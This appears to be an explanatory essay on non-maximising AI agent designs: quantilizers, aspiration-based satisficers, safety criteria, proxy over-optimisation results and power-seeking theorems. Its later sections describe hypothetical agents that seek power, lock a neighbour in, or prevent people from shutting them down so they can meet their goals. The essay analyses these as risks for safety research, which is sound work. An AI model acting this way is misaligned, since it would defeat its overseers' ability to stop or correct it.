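Taylor's bound applies to a single choice, and repeated choices can weaken it greatly. If a 0.1-quantilizer chooses separately on each of seven days, a particular sequence of actions can become 10⁷ times as likely as under the base distribution. Taylor imagined a program that buys or sells one share every minute, each with a base probability of 1/2. Another computer records the trades as ones and zeros and, after a million minutes, runs the record as a program. The trades could spell out the source code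 of a hostile AI even though no single trade was more than twice as likely as under the base distribution.

The agent could instead rank whole sequences and choose from the top tenth of those. This would restore the limit of 10, but the number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* avoids this problem for Markov decision processes with finitely many states. It replaces the general hidden cost with an unknown penalty in the reward for each step, and gives an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially. The chosen policy doesn't need to remember earlier states. But the method assumes that harm adds up step by step, while in Taylor's trading example all the harm comes from the combination of trades.

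LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. The quantilizer's bound is still a useful standard for other rules, because it sets a precise limit on how much more likely a harmful action can become.

### Picking from everything acceptable

A designer who has no distribution they trust might let the agent choose uniformly at random from all policies that meet its goal. Heitzig has two objections to this.

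Choosing among acceptable plans may be intractable when a task takes many steps. An agent with two actions in each of 300 states has 2³⁰⁰ deterministic policies, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The agent can't list them all and cross out the unacceptable ones, so it needs a method that chooses one step at a time, as the aspiration algorithm does.

Heitzig also objects that unsafe policies may not be rare. If a third of the acceptable policies do serious damage, an agent that picks one uniformly at random will do serious damage a third of the time. This objection is weaker against Taylor's quantilizer, because a base distribution taken from human behaviour can give harmful plans little weight however many there are. But people can't provide such a distribution for a task that nobody has done.

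Dima and colleagues, who include Heitzig, are more favourable to randomness. They argue that choosing at random among adequate actions can itself be a safety measure, since a random action is unlikely to be special in a harmful way. Whether this is true depends on how much precision the harm requires. A random sequence of keystrokes will almost certainly fail to steal a password, but most random walks across a room full of vases will break one. Heitzig therefore wants to rely mainly on explicit safety criteria.

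### Fourteen apples in a week

Writing a good criterion is harder than it looks. Heitzig describes an agent that must come home with 14 apples after seven days. Each day it can harvest or eat up to six apples. The obvious moderate plan is to harvest two a day.

On the first day, the agent can reach any total from −42 to 42. If it harvests *a* apples that day, the range becomes *a* − 36 to *a* + 36. Since 14 is still attainable whatever the agent does then, every action has an aspiration of 14, and the agent can use a safety criterion to choose among them.

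Heitzig first tries penalising extreme aspirations, those near either end of the feasibility interval. On a common scale, the penalty for harvesting *a* apples is (14 − *a*)². The agent minimises this by harvesting six on the first day. It then needs eight more, so it harvests six on the second day and two on the third, and rests for the rest of the week.

Penalizing extreme steps in proportion to *a*², which seems a natural correction, makes the agent harvest nothing for as long as it can. After four idle days, it can harvest at most 18 apples in the three days left. Doing nothing on the fifth day would limit it to 12, so it harvests two that day and then has to harvest six on each of the last two days.

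Adding the two penalties doesn't solve the problem either. On the first day, harvesting six costs 8² + 6² = 100, while harvesting five costs 9² + 5² = 106, so the agent still takes the maximum. Here are the harvests under each rule:

| Day | Penalise extreme aspirations | Penalise extreme steps | Add both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
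| 5 to 7 | 0, 0, 0 | 2, 6, 6 | 1 in all |

Heitzig blames the failures on looking only one step ahead. The penalty on aspirations counts a large remaining task as extreme, so the agent rushes to shrink it without regard to how hard it is working now. The penalty on steps has the opposite fault, because it doesn't count the work left for later.

The sum includes both, but it treats everything that remains as a single step. If the agent still needs *R* apples and takes *a* now, *a*² + (*R* − *a*)² is smallest when *a* is half of *R*. Half of 14 is seven, which is above the daily limit, so the agent takes six. It then takes half of the remaining eight, half of the remaining four, and so on.

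A criterion that looked to the end of the week could recognise that the agent can spread the rest over six days. If the agent harvests *a* today and divides the remainder evenly, the squares of all seven harvests add up to

*a*² + (14 − *a*)²/6.

The total is smallest at *a* = 2, where it is 28. The plans in the first two columns of the table both have a total of 76. However, to calculate the later terms, the agent has to predict what it will do on later days, and in a larger task this takes far more computation than checking today's action.

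### Disordering potential

Dima and colleagues propose criteria that depend on what could happen up to the end of a task. One is disordering potential, which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried, or if something inside it failed. This criterion is meant to keep the agent out of states from which it could cause chaos, even if it doesn't plan to. They relate disordering potential loosely to power-seeking.

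They measure unpredictability with Shannon entropy, the average of −log *P* over the possible futures, where *P* is a future's probability. With *N* equally likely futures, the entropy is log *N*. The disordering potential *H* is zero when the task is over. For earlier states, the agent works backwards:

*H*(*s*, *a*) = Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × [−log P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) + *H*(*s*′)],

*H*(*s*) = log Σ exp *H*(*s*, *a*),

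where the first sum runs over the possible next states and the second over the actions. The second line comes from finding the policy that maximises entropy, which takes each action with probability proportional to exp *H*(*s*, *a*).

In the original apple market, the butler can buy one pack or two, so the market has a potential of log 2. Staying at home leads to one future and has a potential of zero. Walking leads to the market for certain and has a potential of log 2. The bus adds the uncertainty about whether the market has closed:

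⅔ × (−log ⅔ + log 2) + ⅓ × (−log ⅓) = log 3.

The butler could make the bus trip equally likely to yield no apples, three apples or six apples. The disordering potential at home is log(1 + 2 + 3) = log 6. To cause the most disorder, the butler would take the bus half the time, walk a third of the time and otherwise stay at home, which would make all six futures equally likely. A butler that wanted a low disordering potential would prefer staying at home to walking, and walking to taking the bus.

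This number doesn't measure whether the futures are good or bad. A butler that can choose among ten colours of shopping bag has a higher potential (log 10) than one that can choose whether to burn down the market (log 2). The recursion also counts randomness in the agent's actions, so two buttons with the same effect add log 2 even though neither makes the world less predictable.

Heitzig's post mentions another farsighted criterion, the expected distance between the state at the start of the task and the state at the end. Someone has to decide how to measure that distance. For the butler, a broken window should presumably count as a bigger change than a missing apple.

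### Staying close to a default policy

Dima and colleagues also suggest preferring actions that resemble those of a default policy, such as one learned by watching people do similar tasks. They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of the agent's probability for an action to the default policy's.

The agent has to estimate this before it knows its own probabilities, because they depend on which candidate actions it picks. With *d* metrics the algorithm picks *d* + 2 candidates, so Dima and colleagues suggest using 1/(*d* + 2) as a rough guess for each. If π⁰(*a*) is the default probability, the divergence for action *a* is

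log[1/((*d* + 2) π⁰(*a*))] + the expected divergence over all later steps.

Suppose the default policy is the human shopper from the quantilizer example. With one metric, the guess is 1/3. If we ignore later steps, walking scores −0.4, taking the bus 0.1, staying at home 0.5 and stripping the tree 5.8. An action the shopper never takes has an infinite score.

A low average divergence is a weaker protection than Taylor's bound. Suppose the default policy causes some disaster one time in a billion. An agent that caused it 1% of the time, and otherwise chose actions in the same proportions as the default, would have a divergence of only about 0.15, but it would be ten million times as likely as the default to cause the disaster. A 0.01-quantilizer could be at most 100 times as likely. The agent's divergence stays low because it is calculated from the logarithm of the ratio, weighted by the agent's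 1% chance of causing the disaster.

### Soft selection

Dima and colleagues advise against simply choosing the action that does best on these criteria. The agent should instead draw each candidate action at random, with probability proportional to

exp(−β × Σ α*ⱼ* *gⱼ*(*a*)),

where *gⱼ*(*a*) is the action's score on criterion *j*, α*ⱼ* is the weight of that criterion, and lower scores are better. The number β controls how strict the agent is. At β = 0 it ignores the criteria, and as β grows it gets closer to always taking the action with the lowest total.

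Heitzig's reason is that the designers may have forgotten some aspect of safety. If so, the combined safety score is another misspecified objective, and an agent that strictly minimised it would have the same problem as a maximiser with a faulty proxy. The same caution applies to criteria for doing the task well. An agent could keep its results predictable by choosing only actions whose aspirations are very close to its current one, but late in a task few such actions may remain, leaving it little scope to choose a safer one. Many people on the SatisfIA team also suspect that some randomness makes an agent safer.

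The butler's trip for 2.5 apples shows how soft selection works when disordering potential is the only criterion and β = 1. The under-achieving candidate can be staying at home or taking the bus, and the butler picks staying at home 75% of the time. The over-achieving candidate can be taking the bus or walking, and the butler picks walking 60% of the time.

The butler still takes the bus on 55% of its trips, although the bus has the worst score. The bus has an aspiration of exactly 2.5, so the butler always takes it whenever it is one of the two candidates. At β = 0 the butler would take the bus 75% of the time, and at β = 5 about 12%. The agent's behaviour therefore depends on the aspirations as well as the criteria, and a designer can't tell from β alone how strict the agent will be.

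Since criteria can have very different scales, Heitzig suggests setting β through the odds. If *L* is the combined score,

β = η/(*L*max − *L*min)

makes the best action *e*^η times as likely as the worst. An η of about 4.6 gives odds of 100 to 1. But if there are 100 of the worst actions for every one of the best, the agent will still pick one of the worst half the time. Harmful options that aren't rare are therefore a problem for soft selection too.

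The designer also has to decide how to combine the criteria. Adding them lets a very good score on one make up for a terrible score on another. Suppose one plan has losses of 0 and 0.8 on two criteria, and another has losses of 0.5 on both. The first plan is better on average, but the second is better if each plan is judged by its worse loss. Heitzig describes a family of formulas that range between these extremes. He also describes a procedure that keeps only the actions in the best tenth of the range on one criterion, filters those by the next, and uses soft selection for the last.

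### Whether the problem moves into the criteria

Strictly minimising a safety criterion could be dangerous. Disordering potential, for example, counts unpredictability from every source, including other people. If a visitor might leave the house by any of eight equally likely routes, this adds log 8 to the potential, and locking the door removes that amount. An agent that strictly minimised the potential would therefore have a reason to lock people in.

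Soft selection limits the expected harm in a way similar to Taylor's bound. Suppose the agent draws a candidate from *n* actions, and the best is *e*^η times as likely as the worst. Then each action has a probability of at most *e*^η/*n*, which is *e*^η times its probability under a uniform choice. If *e*^η is 100, the expected hidden harm from the draw is at most 100 times what it would be if the agent ignored the criteria and chose uniformly. A 0.01-quantilizer has the same limit relative to its base distribution.

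The difference is that nobody has reason to trust the uniform distribution. If soft selection limits each candidate to 100 times its uniform probability, locking the door stays rare when it is one of a million candidates, but the limit has no effect when it is one of three. The limits also multiply over repeated steps, as they do for a quantilizer. After ten steps with this limit, a particular sequence could be up to 10²⁰ times as likely as under uniform choices.

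Adding divergence from a default policy to the criteria can improve this. The score for divergence contains −log π⁰(*a*), so exp(−*βαg*) contains the factor π⁰(*a*)^(*βα*). Ignoring later steps, when *βα* = 1 the agent starts from the default probabilities and adjusts them by the other criteria. The limit is then relative to human behaviour instead of a uniform choice, provided the odds cover only the other criteria. The agent would seldom lock the door, because people seldom lock their visitors in. But the agent then depends on good demonstrations, as a quantilizer does, and the other criteria were supposed to reduce that dependence.

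The problem of a misspecified objective therefore moves into the criteria, but in a weaker form. The agent optimises the criteria only to a limited degree, and reusing them for many tasks gives designers more chances to find mistakes than writing a new objective for each task would. How weak the problem becomes depends on β. If β is too high, the agent approaches a strict minimiser of a faulty score, and if it is too low, the criteria hardly affect what the agent does. Neither Heitzig nor Dima and colleagues give a way to calculate a safe value, which would depend on how common harmful actions are and how well the criteria detect them.

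## When aiming for less avoids over-optimisation

The agent uses safety criteria to choose among plans that already meet its threshold or fall within its range. These criteria matter more when the acceptable plans can be more harmful, and in simple models we can calculate exactly how harmful those plans can be.

### An invented example

Suppose an agent chooses an effort *x* between 0 and 10. The proxy is 10*x*, and the true value, which the agent can't see, is

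10*x* − *x*².

The *x*² term is a harm that the proxy omits, and it grows faster than the benefit. The true value rises to 25 at *x* = 5 and falls back to zero at *x* = 10, while the proxy keeps rising.

| Agent | Effort | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 10 | 0 |
| Satisficer with threshold 50, searching upward from zero | 5 | 25 |
| Satisficer with threshold 50, picking uniformly from all acceptable efforts | 5 to 10 | 16.7 on average |
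| Satisficer with threshold 50, settling ties by the highest proxy | 10 | 0 |
| Agent that keeps the proxy between 45 and 55 | 4.5 to 5.5 | At least 24.75 |
| Agent that makes the proxy average 50 by tossing a coin | 0 or 10 | 0 |

With the same threshold, a satisficer can get either the best possible result or the maximiser's result, depending on how it chooses. A satisficer that picks at random gains nothing from the threshold, because an agent that picked uniformly from all efforts between 0 and 10 would also average 16.7. The threshold rules out low efforts, but in this example low efforts are no worse than high ones.

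### Where the threshold or range lies

These results also depend on 50 being the ideal proxy value. With a threshold of 90, the satisficer that searches upward stops at *x* = 9 and gets only 9. An agent that keeps the proxy between 85 and 95 gets between 4.75 and 12.75.

For the satisficer that picks at random, 50 isn't even the best threshold. If *a* is the lowest acceptable effort, its average true value is

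(50 + 5*a* − *a*²)/3,

which is highest at *a* = 2.5. The designer should therefore set the threshold at 25, which gives an average of 18.75. An agent that tends to overshoot needs a lower threshold than one that stops as soon as it can.

Aiming for a range leaves more room for error. Since the true value equals 25 − (*x* − 5)², an effort that is off by 0.5 loses 0.25, and one that is off by 1 loses 1. A designer who mistakenly centres the range on 60 and allows 5 either way will lose at most 2.25. These losses are small because the curve is flat near its peak. If the true value dropped sharply just above *x* = 5, as it might if that much effort broke a machine, the same mistake could lose much more.

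### Hitting the average and missing every time

The agent that tosses a coin has the right average effort and gets nothing for it. If an agent's average effort is *m*, its expected true value is

25 − (*m* − 5)² − Var(*x*),

where Var is the variance. Aiming at the wrong place causes the first loss, and spread around the aim causes the second. The coin toss has *m* = 5 and a variance of 25, so the spread uses up the whole value.

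SatisfIA's researchers also warned that an agent aiming for an average temperature might choose at random between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect. The average across the two outcomes would be right, but neither outcome would have that temperature. Their step-by-step algorithm is meant to avoid such lotteries, but its guarantee doesn't rule them out.

The designer can limit the spread by adding a second metric, the square of the proxy. If the proxy has to average 50 and its square can average at most 2,600, the variance of the proxy is at most 2,600 − 50² = 100. The variance of the effort is then at most 1, and so is the loss. Dima and colleagues' algorithm could enforce both limits, since it accepts convex sets of expected Totals. The world model would have to track the proxy's running total, because how much a step changes the square depends on that total.

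A guarantee on the average is enough when the results add up before anyone relies on them, as when the household's good and bad weeks for apples roughly cancel out. It is dangerous when each result matters separately. For example, a hospital that gave half its patients no insulin and the other half a double dose would still meet its target for the average dose.

### What the proxy leaves out

In the effort example, holding the proxy constant also holds the hidden cost constant, because both depend only on *x*. Often, however, the harm is to something that can change while the proxy stays the same.

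*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, and each attribute has a lowest possible value. An agent maximises a proxy that includes only some of the attributes. The paper proves that if the agent settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy.

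Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100, which represents limited attention and screen space. The proxy is based only on ad revenue and engagement quality, because they are easier to measure. Suppose the proxy is the sum of those two, no attribute can fall below zero, and the system starts with high diversity and well-being.

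| State | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best possible | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest proxy | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| Proxy of 10, with waste | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

A maximiser leaves the designers worse off than if they had never switched it on. An agent told to bring the proxy to 10 may reach the best possible state, but it may also end in the last row, which is worse than the maximiser's outcome. The proof about omitted attributes doesn't apply to this agent because it has no reason to sacrifice well-being once the proxy reaches 10, though it also has no reason to protect it.

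Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider an agent that keeps every omitted attribute constant. If the proxy weighs the included attributes correctly, any rise in the proxy also raises true value, even for a maximiser. But someone has to enforce this requirement for a large and partly unknown list of attributes. This requirement can also leave the agent with nothing to do. In the example, the four squares already add up to 100 at the start, so the system can't raise the proxy without lowering diversity or well-being.

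They also describe a weaker rule that lets the agent lower an omitted attribute only as far as the proxy requires. A maximiser following this rule still ends with a true value of 14.1. If an agent follows the rule but aims for a proxy of 10, split evenly between revenue and engagement, diversity and well-being must use up the remaining 50 units between them, and neither can rise above 7. The true value is then between 18 and 20. In this example, combining the target with the rule can't leave the designers worse off than at the start if the agent splits the target evenly, though either one alone can. This is a good argument for combining an aspiration with a safety criterion that penalises unnecessary change.

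Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a stronger result. For any level of true value, however low, maximising the proxy will eventually push the true value to that level or below if some omitted attribute can fall far enough. The result assumes compactness, which means roughly that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or bad.

The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, thinks compactness is the wrong condition. He imagines a world with happiness *x* and beauty *y*, neither of which can fall below zero. The true value is *x* + *y*, and the affordable states are those with

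2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20.

If the proxy is happiness alone, a maximiser ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. That is worse than a starting point of 3 units of each, but slightly better than a starting point of 2 each. Compactness holds in both cases, so a designer can't use it to predict whether maximising the proxy will make things worse than they are now.

Neth also considers compactness too strict, because it never holds if there is a limit to how bad things can get, and the harm can still occur with such a limit. If he compresses the true value into a scale from 0 to 1 without changing which states are better, the maximiser still ends up with no beauty.

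Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance. It requires that some omitted attribute is now above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. When the condition holds, a maximiser that settles into a final state always leaves things worse than it found them. In Neth's example, the condition holds if the starting state has 3 units of each attribute, because the total without beauty can't exceed 4.25, but it fails if the starting state has 2 units of each.

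His comparison with the starting point also helps in setting a target. Suppose the world starts with 3 units each of happiness and beauty, and the agent lowers beauty only as far as its happiness target requires. Any target from 3 to 4 keeps the total at 6 or more, since 4 units of happiness still leave room for 2 of beauty. Targets above 4 make things worse than doing nothing. If the world started at the best possible state, with about 3.3 units of each, any other target would do harm. The range of useful targets for a single attribute therefore shrinks as the starting state becomes better balanced.

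These results concern where a maximiser ends up, and neither paper covers how long it takes to get there. The trade-offs also come from the assumption that increasing any attribute always uses resources. While spare resources remain, even a maximiser may improve the proxy for some time without lowering any other attribute.

### When the proxy has the wrong weights

A proxy can include everything people care about and still weigh it badly. Heitzig and Simon Dima built two models of this for *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* (2024), SatisfIA's sequence of online posts. In the first, an agent divides a household's budget among several goods, each of which adds less and less value as the household gets more of it. The true value is a weighted sum of the logarithms of the amounts, so it is best to spend in proportion to the weights. If good *j* deserves a share *wⱼ* of the budget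 and the agent gives it *vⱼ*, the loss is proportional to

Σ *wⱼ* log(*wⱼ*/*vⱼ*).

The loss grows without limit as the share of a valued good approaches zero, which happens when the agent's estimates put almost no weight on that good.

In this model, a satisficer can do much worse than a maximiser. Suppose two goods are equally valuable, but the agent's proxy values the first nine times as much as the second. A maximiser spends 90% of the budget on the first good, and the formula gives a loss of 0.5. If the designer sets the threshold at the proxy score of an even split, a satisficer accepts any plan that puts between 50% and about 99.9% of the budget into the first good. At the upper end, the loss is about 2.8, more than five times the maximiser's. An agent told to match the even split's score exactly could also choose the 99.9% plan, because it has the same proxy score.

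Aiming for a lower score therefore doesn't always mean acting more moderately. In the effort example, a lower proxy score always meant less effort, but in this one an agent can miss the highest score by going too far or not far enough.

Heitzig and Dima also simulated many households with uncertain weights, ranked about 1,000 budgets by the agent's estimates, and compared this ranking with the true values. When estimates were typically off by a factor of about 2.7, average true value rose all the way to the top-ranked budget, so maximising the proxy worked best. When they were typically off by a factor of about 20, average true value rose until about the 95th percentile, then fell sharply across the top 50 budgets. An agent that always took the budget at the 95th percentile would then do better than a maximiser, but a quantilizer drawing from the top 5% would choose only among the 50 budgets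 where true value fell.

According to SatisfIA, turning a measure into an agent's objective "will usually lead to unintended consequences and side-effects". The shopping model supports this only when the estimates are very poor. But the model leaves out side effects on anything other than the goods, so it probably understates the danger of maximising.

In the second model, a person cares about five quantities and ranks 20 example states, with occasional mistakes. The agent tries to infer the person's whole utility function from this ranking. Heitzig and Dima ran 100 simulations in which the agent scored 1,000 new states each time. The state it ranked highest was among the truly best 10% about a quarter of the time, but also among the worst 20% about a quarter of the time. They point out that a random choice would land in the worst 20% only a fifth of the time, though with 100 simulations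 this difference could easily be chance. Still, the top-ranked state was in the better half only about half the time, so maximising here was a gamble with more extreme results in both directions.

### Rare but enormous errors

A proxy can also be accurate for nearly every plan and wildly wrong for a few. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy as

*U* = *V* + *X*,

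where *V* is the true value and *X* is an error that doesn't depend on it. They ask what happens to the average of *V* among plans with *U* ≥ *t* as the threshold *t* rises. They note that this could model a satisficer that takes random acceptable actions.

The answer depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly larger errors become rarer. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Wealth is distributed roughly this way, unlike height. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, then as the threshold rises, the average true value of the acceptable plans eventually falls back to the average of all plans. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic, although it means only that the selection achieves nothing. If the error has a light enough tail and the true value has no upper limit, the average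 instead grows without limit.

An invented example shows why. Suppose plans' true values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy is exact for 999 plans in 1,000 and too high for the other one, by an amount equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. (An error with an upper limit isn't strictly heavy-tailed, but this one has the same effect at the thresholds below.) The table gives the average true value if the agent picks an acceptable plan at random.

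| *t* | Proxy at least *t* | Proxy between *t* and *t* + 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

Out of a million plans, about 32 have a true value of at least 4, while about 960 only appear to because of an error. The satisficer therefore nearly always picks one of the erroneous plans. An upper bound of 5 removes most of these, leaving about 31 good plans and 10 bad ones. Between 5 and 6, there is less than one good plan per million, but there are still about 10 bad ones. An upper bound lets the designer aim higher, but only within a range where good plans outnumber bad ones.

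An agent that only has to meet a target on average can exploit such errors even more easily. To raise its average proxy by 5, for example, it could act as before except that one time in 1,000 it takes a plan with a false reading of 5,000. Kwa and colleagues prove that when a policy's proxy readings are heavy-tailed, another policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy and an arbitrarily small Kullback–Leibler divergence from the first. If the true value is light-tailed, its average hardly improves. In the example, if the agent would normally take such a plan one time in a million, the divergence is only about 0.006. An upper bound on the average doesn't prevent this, because the average is already on target.

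Capping the utility of each result helps, as it did with the raffle ticket. Kwa and colleagues likewise distinguish a bounded reward, which prevents this failure, from a bounded function of the average reward, which can encourage it. Once such a function is nearly at its maximum, an agent penalised for diverging from its original policy gains more by moving closer to it than by finding good plans. However, an agent with capped utility is still indifferent between a good plan above the cap and a false reading above it.

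The cap is a drawback when the true value itself is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. If its designers cap the profits and losses it counts, the agent has no incentive to consider huge gains or losses, which may matter more than all the others combined.

They acknowledge that errors probably depend on the true value in practice, and selection can then fail even when the errors are light-tailed. In their example, the proxy is exact for very good and very bad plans, but has a bell-shaped error with standard deviation 2 for plans with true values between −1 and 1. A high threshold selects mediocre plans with lucky errors. They say the average true value of the selected plans approaches 0 as the threshold rises, but it should approach 1, because plans with a true value near 1 need slightly less luck to pass. Either way, the average stops growing. It would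 grow without limit if all plans had this error, so making the proxy more accurate for the best plans makes selection worse here.

Kwa and colleagues sampled the scores of two open reward models, which are trained to predict human ratings of text, and most of the results looked light-tailed. This is mildly reassuring about rare enormous errors, but it gives little evidence about errors that depend on the true value.

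### Who has to know what

A person can set a good range without knowing where over-optimisation begins. The household can work out its apple order from what it eats, even if it knows nothing about the harm a very determined shopper could do. In the effort example, people who needed a proxy of only 30 could ask for 30 and get a true value of 21, most of what was available. This works when people have enough long before the harm begins, but not for an aim such as curing as many patients as possible, where no natural amount is enough.

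Past records can also suggest a range. The call centre manager could have someone phone a sample of customers to ask whether their problems had been solved, and might find that at around 10 closed calls an hour, the number of closed calls was close to the number of solved problems. But the records cover only the methods staff used at the time. A new agent could close 10 calls an hour by solving a few easy problems and hanging up on everyone else, so the manager would also have to limit the number of calls that end early, or keep phoning customers.

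Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest that a person should update the proxy often while the agent works, so that it includes the attributes where a little more of the resources would do the most good. In the recommendation example, these are revenue and engagement at first. If progress is even, extra resources would do equal good in all four attributes once each reaches 5, and the person should then stop the agent. This method guarantees improvement up to that point if the agent doesn't waste resources or move too fast between checks. But the person has to know how much each attribute matters in every state. Neth objects that anyone who could measure all this would hardly need a proxy.

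Neth suggests a less demanding approach, which he calls "chill optimization". People let the agent pursue the best proxy they have, stop it when the true value starts to fall, and then look for a better proxy. They only need to know whether things are getting better or worse. Neth acknowledges that even this can be hard, because the damage may appear late or have some other cause.

In the effort example, suppose the agent raises its effort steadily and the operator notices the decline in true value only when *x* reaches 7. The true value is then 21, which is still fairly good. If the operator never notices, the true value falls to zero. An upper bound of 80 on the proxy would be far from ideal, but it would keep the true value from falling below 16 before the operator noticed the decline.

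## Power-seeking and conflict under modest goals

An upper bound on a proxy limits how far an agent pushes the proxy, but not the means it uses. A commenter on SatisfIA's first post considered this the real danger. An agent might want only a few trillion paperclips. At about a gram each, three trillion would take three million tonnes of steel, less than 0.2% of a year's world production. But people who heard of the plan would shut the agent down, so its surest way to get the paperclips might be to stop them from being able to interfere. The commenter concluded that the problem is conflicting goals, not maximisation, and that quantilizers are a dead end for much the same reason.

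### A neighbour in the way

The apple market example shows when a modest order leads to this kind of conflict. Suppose the butler's order is still for 2.5 expected apples, but a neighbour objects to its walks to the market and may stop it on the way, in which case it brings home nothing. The butler can prevent this by locking the neighbour in first.

| Chance that the neighbour stops the butler | Attainable apples if the neighbour stays free | Attainable apples if the butler locks the neighbour in |
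|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 to 4.8 | 0 to 6 |
| 60% | 0 to 2.4 | 0 to 6 |

In the first row, the butler can get 2.5 apples whether or not it locks the neighbour in, so it can use its safety criteria to choose. In the second row, it can get 2.5 only by locking the neighbour in. This is then the only over-achieving action under SatisfIA's algorithm, and the butler takes it every time, whatever its safety criteria. It is also the only acceptable plan for a satisficer with a threshold of 2.5.

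A maximiser and a butler with a capped utility would both lock the neighbour in at either chance. The capped butler would do so because it raises its chance of success, just as buying another pack does. The aspiration-based butler does better than both, but only when the order is small enough to fill despite the neighbour.

Heitzig agreed that conflicting goals are a severe problem, though he doubted that safety has a single central problem. He offered the aspiration-based design as only one ingredient of safety, and possibly a necessary one. In his view, an AI system's goals come directly or indirectly from tasks that authorised people give it, so a conflict over goals is ultimately a conflict between people. He therefore thought the system should refuse to make a trillion paperclips, because that would probably interfere with what other people want. For the most powerful systems, he suggested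 that a human jury might have to approve the AI's plans. He expected such a system to reject almost every order to maximise something.

Refusing tasks would stop the paperclip order but might not help the neighbour, because an order for 2.5 apples looks harmless and the harm appears only in the plan. A jury that reviewed plans could catch it if the plan mentioned the locked door. The system would also need to predict which tasks other people would object to, and SatisfIA's researchers consider human preferences hard to learn.

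### Counting the goals that favour power

An agent may have a reason to gain power even when nobody opposes it, because power gives it more ways to succeed. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) argue in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that this applies to satisficers as well as maximisers. They count an agent as seeking power when it moves towards states from which it could do well at a wide range of goals, and the simplest example is staying alive.

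Their example is a simplified game of Pac-Man with three possible endings. Either a ghost eats Pac-Man at once, or he survives and finishes with a cherry or an apple. Suppose the endings have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, in any order. A maximiser picks the ending worth 10, while a satisficer with a threshold of 3 picks at random between the endings worth 10 and 5.

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Chance that the maximiser survives | Chance that the satisficer survives |
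|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1/2 |

The satisficer favours survival in two of the six rows and is evenly split in the other four. Turner and Tadepalli say two-thirds of the rows favour survival for satisficers too, but their figures show one-third.

Averaged over the six rows, both agents survive two-thirds of the time. Any agent that looks only at the utilities would do the same, because two of the three endings require survival and each ending takes each value equally often. Aiming for an exact value doesn't lower this rate, since an agent that always picks the ending worth 5 also survives in four of the six rows.

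### What the theorem covers

The general result depends on retargetability, meaning that changing a parameter of a decision procedure, usually the utility function, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Let *A* and *B* be two sets of outcomes, and let *p*(*A* | θ) be the probability that the procedure picks an outcome in *A* when its parameter is θ. The procedure is *n*-retargetable from *A* to *B* if, for every θ that makes *A* more likely than *B*, there are *n* ways of rearranging θ that make *B* more likely. The rearranged parameters must all be different, even when they come from different values of θ.

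Each version that favours *A* then has *n* versions of its own that favour *B*. So among all the rearrangements of any one θ,

(number that favour *B*) ≥ *n* × (number that favour *A*).

In the Pac-Man game, *A* is death by the ghost and *B* contains the two fruit endings, the cherry and the apple. The ghost's utility can be swapped with either fruit's, so *n* = 2. For the maximiser, four rows favour *B* and two favour *A*, compared with two and none for the satisficer.

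Turner and Tadepalli prove the inequality for a satisficer that picks uniformly among the options at or above its threshold. The proof requires *B* to contain *n* copies of *A*. Roughly, this means that swapping outcomes can turn *A* into *n* different parts of *B* without changing the full set of options. The inequality then holds for every threshold and every utility function over a finite list of outcomes. They also prove it for quantilizers with a uniform base distribution, but not for those whose base distribution favours ordinary human behaviour.

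The theorem gives every rearrangement of a goal equal weight, so it can't be used to estimate how often designers would give an agent a goal that favours power. Nobody would ask for most rearrangements of a sensible goal. But designers who don't know what their objective will favour in a new situation may be doing something close to choosing a rearrangement at random.

The satisficer in the theorem also picks among final outcomes and knows how to reach them. An agent that instead chose each of Pac-Man's moves at random would soon be caught by the ghost. Turner and Tadepalli compare the difference to that between driving to a randomly chosen destination and turning the steering wheel at random.

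They therefore expect better training methods to be more retargetable. In the adventure game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the older learning algorithm DQN never leaves the first room, so no choice of reward can send it elsewhere. An algorithm that can explore a few more rooms will stay in the first room for a key if keys are worth more than swords, and will leave to fetch a sword if the designer swaps the two rewards.

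A low threshold can even make power-seeking more likely. Suppose an agent can reach one outcome without taking over a factory and another 999 by taking it over. If ten outcomes are acceptable, including the one that doesn't need the factory, a satisficer that picks at random among them takes over the factory 90% of the time. If the designer lowers the threshold until all 1,000 are acceptable, this rises to 99.9%. A maximiser that preferred the outcome without the factory would leave the factory alone.

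### Agents that also check for safety

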